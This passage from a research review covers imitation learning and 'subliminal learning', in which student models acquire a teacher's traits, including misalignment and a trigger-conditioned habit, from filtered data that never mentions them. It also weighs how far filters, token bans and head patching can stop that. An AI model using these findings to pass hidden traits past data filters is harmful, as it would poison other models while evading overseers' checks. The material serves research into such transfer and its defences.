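One reason is that a trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps for the student to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two models judged samples of 10,000 wrong-answer traces and rated the intermediate steps as correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that wrong-answer traces written by a model can teach more than correct ones written by people, possibly because the model's writing is closer to what the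 student would produce.

Correctness does seem to matter for some problems. According to *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), training only on correct traces did 4.78% better on the AIME 2024 competition problems than training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, but the mixture did 1.66% better on the hardest of those problems. A mistake may be useful on hard problems if the trace later identifies it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that keeping erroneous steps may help models learn to check their work and backtrack, whereas removing repetitive steps can improve performance. If so, repetition is closer to a useless step than a mistake is.

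#### Traces about a different problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each problem with an unrelated trace. They trained models with 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes, using 500,000 examples for each model. The correct traces listed the cells that a standard search algorithm, A*, examined on its way to the goal. For the swapped traces, they shuffled these lists among the mazes, so that each example contained one maze, the search trace from another, and the correct path through the first.

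They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 50,000 examples with the search written out in English. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on the type of maze used in training and on an unfamiliar type with long corridors.

| Training examples | From scratch, familiar | From scratch, unfamiliar | Pretrained, familiar | Pretrained, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
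| Correct trace, then path | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped trace, then path | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The models trained from scratch did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones. When the training mazes were made by placing walls at random instead, the models did much better with swapped traces, at 89.1% against 56.2%. A repeat from a different random starting point gave a smaller gap, 86.8% against 64.9%. Without any trace, accuracy fell to 10%, so the models needed a trace even though its content was incidental. Nobody knows what the irrelevant text does for the model. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that it works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct solution more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

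Rewarding the model for correct paths did not make its traces more relevant. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of familiar mazes, but none of its traces was a valid search of the maze it was given. A child who copies every step at first and later works out which ones matter should eventually drop the useless ones. But the reward didn't penalize irrelevant traces, and the model may have needed them to find the path.

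The results were different for the pretrained model. Training on paths alone raised its score from 1.3% to 99.7%, so the swapped traces, which raised it to 98.0%, added nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues compare the 98.0% with the score before training, and so describe the model's results as largely consistent with the others. On the unfamiliar mazes in the table, only correct traces helped, by about 21 points. On a third type, with winding caves, the model scored 61.5% after training on paths alone, 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with swapped ones.

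This agrees with the low score that Li and colleagues found when they filled traces with steps from other problems. Irrelevant steps may mislead a pretrained model because it has already learned to use earlier text to predict what comes next. A model trained from scratch on swapped traces starts without that habit. The evidence that the meaning of a trace doesn't matter is therefore much stronger for small models trained from scratch than for the pretrained models people usually fine-tune.

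Traces and answers can be only weakly related in pretrained models too. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned models on questions with correct answers and either correct or incorrect traces. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems, and training on incorrect traces did not necessarily lower accuracy.

These experiments mostly measure whether damaging the traces lowers accuracy, but a student could copy every useless step and still score well. None of them adds a harmless, pointless step to otherwise correct traces and counts how often the student repeats it, which would be the direct counterpart of tapping the box.

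### When the student learns the wrong cue

A model can also learn to base the right action on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well. When the model is driving, the light comes on only once the car is braking, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model that can't see the dashboard drives better, although it has less information.

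Braking is useful, unlike tapping the puzzle box, but the light that the model uses to decide when to brake is incidental. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the light is on in all the relevant ones. The preschoolers with the musical toy, by contrast, could tell which actions were unnecessary because they had seen some sequences succeed without them.

The problem comes up often in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) points out that if a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with models that see recent history and learn to repeat the previous action. A driving model that knows its own speed can similarly learn that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), researchers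 have fixed many of these cases one at a time, but nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. A more general but expensive remedy is to ask the expert what to do in situations the learner gets into. Some researchers instead attribute the problem to the mismatch between the situations in training and those the learner later creates.

Supervised fine-tuning creates similar conditions, since the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens. For example, the student could learn to write "Therefore" after a certain amount of working rather than when the working supports a conclusion. The two would usually coincide in training, so the loss would be nearly the same whichever rule the student learned.

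### Copying from examples in the prompt

A model can also copy mistakes from examples in its prompt. These examples don't change its weights, so the effect lasts only while they are in the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it has learned across prompts. Evidence about one kind of copying therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how this happens inside models. They gave models examples with either correct or incorrect labels and read off a prediction at each layer. The two sets of examples had similar effects in the early layers, but after a certain layer, accuracy with the incorrect examples got steadily worse. The decline seemed to be partly caused by a set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that copied false labels from the earlier examples.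 Disabling those heads reduced the drop in accuracy.

Newer reasoning models can also copy from the prompt, even when the example is correct. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case where the worked example used the digits 1 to 8 to form two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. It split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The new problem also used the digits 1 to 8 but asked for a number divisible by 22. The model reused the two groups and the total of 18, and overlooked what divisibility by 22 requires.

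## Traits passed on through data that never mention them

A model trained on another model's outputs can acquire a trait from it even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. In their best-known example, a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

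### From a favourite animal to a list of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows the original procedure. The teacher is an ordinary model with a system prompt that begins, for example, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The experimenters ask it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the prompt about cats, and the experimenters train it on 10,000 of the remaining replies with supervised fine-tuning. They then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each, and count how often it names the teacher's favourite.

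The number lists look ordinary. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), a teacher model with an owl prompt repeated the five numbers it had received and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857.

Cloud and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4.1 models. According to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That control is important because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals even if the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote code instead of numbers.

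Worse traits carried over too. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher, which gave malicious answers, write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations such as 666 and 911. Students trained on these lists still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. In a replication, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, classified 29.55% of such a student's answers as misaligned.

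Reasoning traces had the same effect. Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, describes an experiment in which misaligned teachers solved math problems step by step, and their solutions looked correct in content and format. Students trained on the filtered solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

Traits mostly fail to transfer between different base models. Brodsky reports that data from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, and that even closely related models did not always pick up each other's traits. Cloud told Brodsky that the effect occurs only when teacher and student derive from the same base model. The press release says this is "mainly" when it occurs, which is a safer claim because Liu and colleagues found some transfer between different models,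 though it was much weaker.

Other groups have reproduced the effect in open models, though not consistently. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama-3.1-8B students named the target animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1. The effect also depends on the LoRA rank and on whether the test prompt matches the training prompt.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

The simplest explanation would be that the filter missed some references to the trait, but there is evidence against this. A model told to love cats might write more nines because cats are supposed to have nine lives. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Scientific American that she suspected such references. A different model should be able to pick up an association that it also learned from human writing, but Qwen2.5 did not pick up the trait from GPT-4.1 nano's data. Cloud also told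 the magazine that models can't tell which numbers go with a trait any better than chance, even when they wrote the numbers themselves.

The lists do carry some meaning, though. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that teachers told to love larger and faster animals wrote larger numbers. But when Kim and Choi gave the lists of a raven teacher and a snail teacher the same average number size, the students picked up just as much of the trait. So the link between animals and number size can be found in the lists, but it doesn't seem to be what the students learn from.

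Whatever the students do learn from, the teacher's prompt must leave some trace in the lists. Liu and colleagues measure it with a *preference gap*. For a reply r to a request x, it is, in simplified form,

G(r) = log p(r | owl prompt, x) − log p(r | neutral prompt, x)

Averaged over replies that the owl teacher writes, G can't be negative, and it is zero only if the owl prompt makes no difference to the replies. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.)

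The trace can be far too small for a reader to notice but still be statistically detectable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the owl prompt raises the chance of writing 087 at each position in a list from 0.10% to 0.12%. In 30,000 lists of ten numbers, 087 would then appear about 360 times instead of 300. That difference of 60 is more than three times the standard deviation expected by chance.

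### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains why learning the trace in the lists would make a model prefer owls. Roughly, if a student and a teacher start from the same weights, a small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let the shared starting weights be θ₀ and the teacher's later weights be θ₀ + Δ_T. The matrix J records how much each output on the training inputs changes with each weight. Near θ₀, the teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

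Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The dot product of the two changes is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if J Δ_T is zero, doesn't move.

The same reasoning applies to the trait. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step of size ε on some loss L, which might be low for a model that favours owls. Then Δ_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀), and the student's step changes L by about

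∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η / ε) ‖J Δ_T‖² ≤ 0

The student's loss on the owl task falls or stays the same, even though the student was never trained on that task and its training inputs need not be about owls. But if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons, and its J is different too. The two factors then no longer combine into a square, so there is no longer a guarantee that the loss won't rise.

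#### How far real training meets the assumptions

Experimenters can easily give teacher and student the same starting weights, but the other assumptions hold less well. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that treating the teacher's training as a single step is an idealization. The student also takes many steps, and its weights are no longer θ₀ after the first. It also trains on filtered samples of tokens rather than the teacher's full output probabilities.

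Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied trait transfer over many training steps in a small image classifier. The network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

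The theorem covers only the student's first step, but 78% of all its steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The average alignment was tiny, with a cosine of 0.0075 where 1 means the same direction, but the student learned to recognize digits because of it. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

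Something similar seems to happen in language models. Liu and colleagues found that the preference gap of a single number list correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that list moved the student towards the trait. When they sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with the student's total movement at 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that increase must come from averaging, which removes noise. But penalising movement towards the trait reduced misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, so the student's movement appears to affect its answers.

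A teacher with a system prompt fits the theorem worst of all. Its weights are exactly the student's, so Δ_T is zero and the theorem implies nothing about it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a *steering vector*, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its lists, with the prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding a constant to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing a bias in its weights, so a prompted teacher would be much closer to the one in the theorem.

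Hadley and Gultepe dispute the claim about the student. In their experiments, students of steered teachers learned something close to the teacher's steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The two research groups mostly used different models, and the question is still open.

A further difficulty is that the theorem concerns plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent failed to pass on the trait in language models. Only an adaptive optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight, succeeded. This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees only the direction of the change, not its size. But the theorem therefore can't predict when transfer will be large enough to notice.

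Shared starting weights are also not enough by themselves to pass on a trait. Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothing, then taught a copy, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same starting weights learned to match the teacher's outputs only on digits. A small fully connected network picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, but convolutional networks picked up almost none. In the convolutional networks, the change that caused the confusion barely affected the outputs for digits.

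### Numbers entangled with animals

The theorem applies to neural networks in general. Two other accounts try to identify the tokens that carry a trait in language models.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that certain numbers and animals are *entangled*, so that making one more probable also makes the other more probable. A language model scores each possible next token i by taking the dot product of its internal state h with a fixed vector uᵢ for that token. There are tens of thousands of tokens, but the vectors have only a few thousand dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. If a prompt about owls shifts h by a small amount a in the direction of u_owl, the score of 087 changes by

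a (u_owl · u_087)

When the dot product of the vectors for "owl" and "087" is positive, a teacher that is more likely to say "owl" also writes "087" slightly more often. The dot product is the same in either order, so a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes slightly more likely to say "owl".

Zur and colleagues tested the link without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning. The two methods succeeded on several of the same animals and failed on several of the same ones. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in the lists of the teacher that loved that animal than in other teachers' lists.

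This is good evidence of a link between the animal and the number, but not that students learn through it. What Zur and colleagues call *subliminal prompting* doesn't change the model's weights, and a number could influence the answer when it appears in a prompt without having that effect in training. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) also notes that a "link" could mean that the animal and the number vary together in the outputs, that their vectors point in similar directions, that the animal can be read from a hidden state, or that this state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others.

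*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers gave a model a favourite digit, passed the preference to a student, and then replaced the output vector the student used to express it. The student showed no preference when the new vector did not overlap with those of related numbers, and the effect on the digit's score tended to grow with the overlap. Entanglement can therefore carry a trait, at least when the trait is a preference for a single token.

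Rare tokens such as 087 don't seem to be necessary, however. If they carried the whole signal, preventing the teacher from writing improbable tokens should stop the transfer. When Zur and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 nano, allowing only tokens with a probability above 5%, the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, but the effect was still substantial. Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal, even though it doesn't change how often each number appears.

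### Where differently biased teachers disagree

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*) found more direct evidence that entanglement is not the full explanation. As Blank and colleagues report, transfer continued even when the students trained only on tokens not entangled with the animal. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the transfer to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens.

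For example, suppose a teacher model told to love owls has written "412, 533". It might favour 654 as the next number, but so might teachers told to love cats or dogs, so 654 wouldn't show which teacher wrote the list. A few numbers later, the owl teacher might favour 087 where the others favour 120. The training data pushes the student towards the owl teacher rather than the others only at that number.

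To test this, Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens during fine-tuning. The student still read these tokens, but they didn't count towards the loss. The masking stopped the trait from being passed on, according to Nief and colleagues. Divergence tokens are a small fraction of the data, so nearly all of the training was the same as before.

A divergence token doesn't have to be improbable. Even a teacher that always writes its most probable token will sometimes write a different token than teachers with other biases would. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that the cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. That finding is evidence against the idea that students learn from rare entangled numbers that occasionally appear.

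The masking experiment shows where the signal is, but not why a particular number pushes the student towards owls. Hadley and Gultepe suspect that the connection is an accident of the model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a connection that depended on meaning. They ran only one version of this test. Accidental connections would also explain why the student needs the same starting weights as the teacher, since a different model would have different accidental connections.

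### How this differs from overimitation

The traces in the number lists are incidental features, because a list of random numbers is just as good without them. But copying them isn't overimitation, because the student can't tell that they are unnecessary. No reader would notice the traces, and the student picks up the trait only by training on the lists. Hadley and Gultepe note that a model can't identify the animal even with thousands of the lists in its prompt.

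The outcome also differs from that of overimitation, in which a child repeats what the adult did. A student model trained on the lists imitates the teacher's slightly unusual choice of numbers, but it also acquires one of the teacher's preferences, which appeared nowhere in the demonstrations.

Subliminal learning isn't just an extreme case of causal opacity. Some children copy more when they can't see how a box works, but they have a reason to, because the odd step might be what releases the prize. The student model has no such reason under the fine-tuning loss.

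Psychologists' explanations for overimitation don't carry over either, because mistaken beliefs about causes, a wish to please and a sense of the proper way to do things have no obvious counterpart in a student model trained on numbers. The experiments also don't test whether the copying would persist after evidence that the traces are useless. Children got such evidence when a second adult skipped the extra steps, but the student model never does.

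Who the teacher is does matter, because passing on a trait depends on whether the teacher and student models started from nearly the same weights. This is entirely different from how preschoolers learn, since they can take an adult's apparent knowledge into account. The student's training data contains no information about the teacher's knowledge or purpose, and it omits the prompt that gave the teacher its trait.

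Unrelated data may instil a trait even without a teacher model. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists of numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. Then they trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists, but excluded from the loss the numbers that pushed it away from that answer. The model's favourite animal changed.

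## When hidden transfer fails, and whether filtering stops it

A student model trained on number lists from a teacher that prefers owls doesn't always acquire that preference. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly on two small open models, to find out when the transfer fails. Later experiments contradict their conclusion that subliminal learning is "a LoRA artifact", but not the measurements behind it.

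### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

The table shows how often students based on Qwen2.5-7B named their teacher's favourite animal, in percent, at different LoRA ranks.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
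| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

Each preference that transferred was strongest at some middle rank and had faded by rank 512. It also disappeared under *full fine-tuning*, which trains all of the model's weights. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

Nief and colleagues suspect that a student can match the teacher's digits either by learning the digits alone or by making a change that produces both the digits and the preference. At some ranks, the combined change is apparently easier to learn.

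### The prompt in training and testing

In the standard setup, Qwen's default system prompt comes before every number list: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues tried replacing it with the same text about ChatGPT and OpenAI, or with nothing. These are the results for wolves at rank 32, in percent:

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
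|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

Students showed a strong preference for wolves only when the test used the Qwen or ChatGPT prompt they had trained with. With an empty prompt, the student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves 12.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The trained preference probably doesn't explain this difference, because the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same. The model may just name wolves about that often when it has no system prompt.

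Using the same prompt in training and testing did not guarantee transfer. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, the preference for cats did not exceed 1.3% at any rank. The position of the text mattered less than its wording. When Nief and colleagues moved the Qwen text from the system prompt to the start of the user's message for the test, the owl preference at rank 64 rose from 21.4% to 52.4%.

LoRA keeps its correction separate from the original weights, so an experimenter can apply it while the model processes some tokens and leave it out for others. The researchers used this to find where in the prompt the effect arises. Students showed most of their preference for cats or eagles when the correction was applied only at the word "Qwen", and very little when it was applied everywhere except that word.

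This makes sense given how the students trained. The word "Qwen" came before every number list, and later tokens draw on it through attention, so a change to what the model computes at that word can influence all the lists. When someone then asks about animals under the same prompt, the same change influences the answer. Without the word, the change has nothing to act on. If the system prompt is empty, the markers that separate the turns of a chat seem to take over this role. (Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for an unwanted trait to the training prompts, relies on a similar dependence.)

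### Whether LoRA is to blame

Cloud and colleagues got the strongest early results with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains its models, and it may use LoRA, so these results neither support nor refute the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) report in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that the service is no longer available for those models, so nobody can rerun the experiments.

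Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) respond to this claim in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer with a shared learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the rise disappeared and transfer was strongest at rank 1. The preference for dolphins now transferred too.

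The amount of data mattered just as much. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student and students at every rank acquired the preference strongly. Repeating lists helped less than adding new ones. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

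Feng and colleagues also showed that factors other than a low rank can help. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists never named the cat, but it did so 78% of the time when a penalty kept its correction small. They suggest that learning a preference takes a simpler change to the model than memorizing thousands of lists. A low rank, a penalty or more lists would all favour the simpler change.

These experiments used the learning rates that gave the most transfer. A trainer would normally choose the learning rates that produce the best predictions on unseen number lists. With those rates, the cat and dolphin preferences still transferred best at low ranks, but the owl and dog preferences barely transferred at any rank. So a trainer who isn't looking for the effect may often avoid it by luck.

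Transfer also depends on how the teacher got its trait. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference through a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. Their students acquired the preference under full fine-tuning from only 10,000 lists. The method also worked in Llama and Phi models, where prompted teachers had passed on little or nothing.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the effect needs LoRA. There is good evidence, though, that full fine-tuning passes on little or nothing that shows in the student's answers when the teacher has only a prompt and the student sees only about 10,000 lists. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. They also reported that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer, but in Feng and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent passed on the preference from 100,000 different lists. It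 did not do so from 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps, so the amount of data seems to explain this disagreement too.

The dependence on the prompt is a separate finding that Feng and colleagues did not test, since they used the model's default system prompt in both training and testing.

Hidden transfer may also fail in some models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral-8B, whether the preference was for animals, actors or politicians. In Qwen2.5-7B, one student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no preference. But the study used only one rank and learning rate, so other settings might produce transfer in Ministral.

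### What a filter can find

A trainer who suspects a hidden trait might try to remove the examples that carry it. How well this works depends on whether a reader could recognize signs of the trait in those examples.

Filtering does not always stop a preference from transferring through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues studied *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher with a preference answers everyday instructions. A filter removes every answer that mentions the preference, along with any that a judge model, told what to look for, finds suspicious. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. In the data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "reverence" or "discernment". A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the sampled answers with such words and only 2% of the rest. Students trained on data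 that Gemini had filtered named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1. This comparison used only one training run, but it suggests that the first filter left in some text whose meaning was related to Catholicism.

Number lists contain much less that a filter can detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the biased teacher's list about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

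### Banning the characters that give a trait away

A biased teacher may use some characters slightly too often across thousands of lists, even if no single list looks suspicious. Kim and Choi tested whether banning those characters would remove the trait. They used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with prompts for 16 traits (eight rare animals and eight emotions). The teachers wrote in six formats without words: three-digit numbers, punctuation, mathematical operators, hexadecimal codes, DNA-like strings and short lines of code.

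For each combination, Kim and Choi compared the teacher with the same model under a neutral prompt to find the character that the teacher overused most in a given position. They banned that character from that position, generated new output and repeated the search. A teacher told to love slugs, for example, wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. After they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after they banned that too, 8 as the third digit.

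Kim and Choi found an overused character in 131 of the 192 combinations, and banning it produced a new one in 102. Neutral prompts produced none in 24 runs. They call the shift to a new character a *balloon effect*, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

The count of 102 doesn't show that the trait itself transferred each time. Between 73% and 96% of the first few overused characters reflected habits that all the traits had in common. For example, telling the model to love anything makes it follow the pattern of the starting numbers less closely. Kim and Choi therefore ran a better test by applying the same bans to all eight animal teachers. They could still match a teacher's output to another sample from the same teacher in 45 of 48 cases, compared with 6 expected by chance, so something specific to each animal had remained.

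They also tried banning every digit while still asking for numbers. The snail teacher wrote "Snail" repeatedly, and when they banned the name, it wrote "snai". This shows how persistent a prompted trait is, but in practice any filter would remove these answers.

### What the students still learned

Kim and Choi tested whether bans prevent transfer by training some student models on number lists from a teacher model that favoured ravens and others on lists from one that favoured snails. They measured transfer as the difference in how strongly the two groups of students favoured ravens over snails.

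Kim and Choi compared bans with *patching*, which changes the teacher internally while it writes. They had traced the trait to two overlapping groups of attention heads. Sixteen "relay" heads pass on information about the animal at the separators between numbers, and eight "identity" heads read the animal's name directly from the prompt. To patch the teacher, they replaced the output of these heads with what the same heads produce under a neutral prompt.

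| Change while the teacher writes | Fall in transfer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on four features | 36% | 3% to 70% |
| Ban on fourteen features | 74% | 42% to 106% |
| Patched relay heads | 46% | 20% to 72% |
| Patched identity heads | 33% | −1% to 67% |
| Patched both groups | 52% | 18% to 87% |

A feature here is one character in one position. Patching 20 random heads had no detectable effect. The drops for the other patches are relative to that control.

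Kim and Choi conclude that bans on surface features can't stop a prompted trait, but patching can block it where the model writes it. The results for students don't support such a sharp contrast. The smaller ban left 64% of the transfer, the larger one left 26%, and the best patch left about half. The intervals are too wide to tell whether the larger ban or the patch works better, and neither removed the transfer completely.

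The transfer was also tiny to begin with. If a student of the snail teacher favoured ravens over snails half the time, a student of the raven teacher would do so about 50.4% of the time. One would expect an effect this small from full fine-tuning on only 3,072 answers. The result is some evidence that full fine-tuning passes on a little of the trait even when the student's answers look unchanged, but it doesn't show how well a ban or a patch would work against a preference as strong as those in LoRA students. Kim and Choi tested students with only one pair of animals, one format and one model.

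Other interventions removed more. When Kim and Choi excluded from the loss the 12% of tokens on which the two teachers' predictions diverged, only 14% of the transfer remained. Blank and colleagues had removed nearly all of it by taking the steering vector out of the teacher. All of these methods share a weakness as defences, because they depend on comparing the biased teacher with a neutral one or one with a different bias. A trainer who suspected the prompt and had a neutral teacher could generate the data with that teacher instead.

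### Prompted and fine-tuned teachers

Kim and Choi also fine-tuned teachers on 200 short answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven", mixed with 400 ordinary answers. Across 144 combinations of trait, format and model, none of these teachers overused any character enough to pass the test. The threshold was higher than for prompted teachers, but the fine-tuned teachers' deviations were also no larger than those of models fine-tuned without a trait.

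Kim and Choi attribute the difference to how each teacher stores its trait. A prompted teacher represents the animal as a concept, including its size, its speed, what kind of animal it is and how its name is spelled. Any of these can influence what the teacher writes, so the trait can still affect its output after some words are banned. A fine-tuned teacher had learned little more than to favour the first piece of the animal's name. When Kim and Choi banned digits and the word "quoll", the quoll teacher wrote words such as "quinoa" and "quell". When they also banned the first piece, they found no further trace of the trait. Teachers trained to say that they disliked an animal promoted its name just as much as teachers trained to like it.

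A ban might therefore work better against a fine-tuned teacher, but this may depend on how the teacher acquired its trait. The teacher here acquired it from 200 short answers that named the animal. Blank and colleagues found that a teacher fine-tuned to have a preference passed it on mostly through a single steering vector, much as a prompted teacher does. Fine-tuned teachers can also pass on skills, which can't be blocked by banning a name.

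### Ordinary distillation

In the experiment closest to ordinary distillation, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in strings of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions, and a filter removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. When both teacher and student used LoRA only in their attention layers, the student reached 59.8%.

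Feng and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and found that full fine-tuning passed on about half as much of the skill as LoRA did. So some hidden transfer from ordinary answers can happen without LoRA or a strange prompt. A more complicated trait was harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained with LoRA on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of such questions in French. In Feng and colleagues' version, fully fine-tuned students never picked up the habit.

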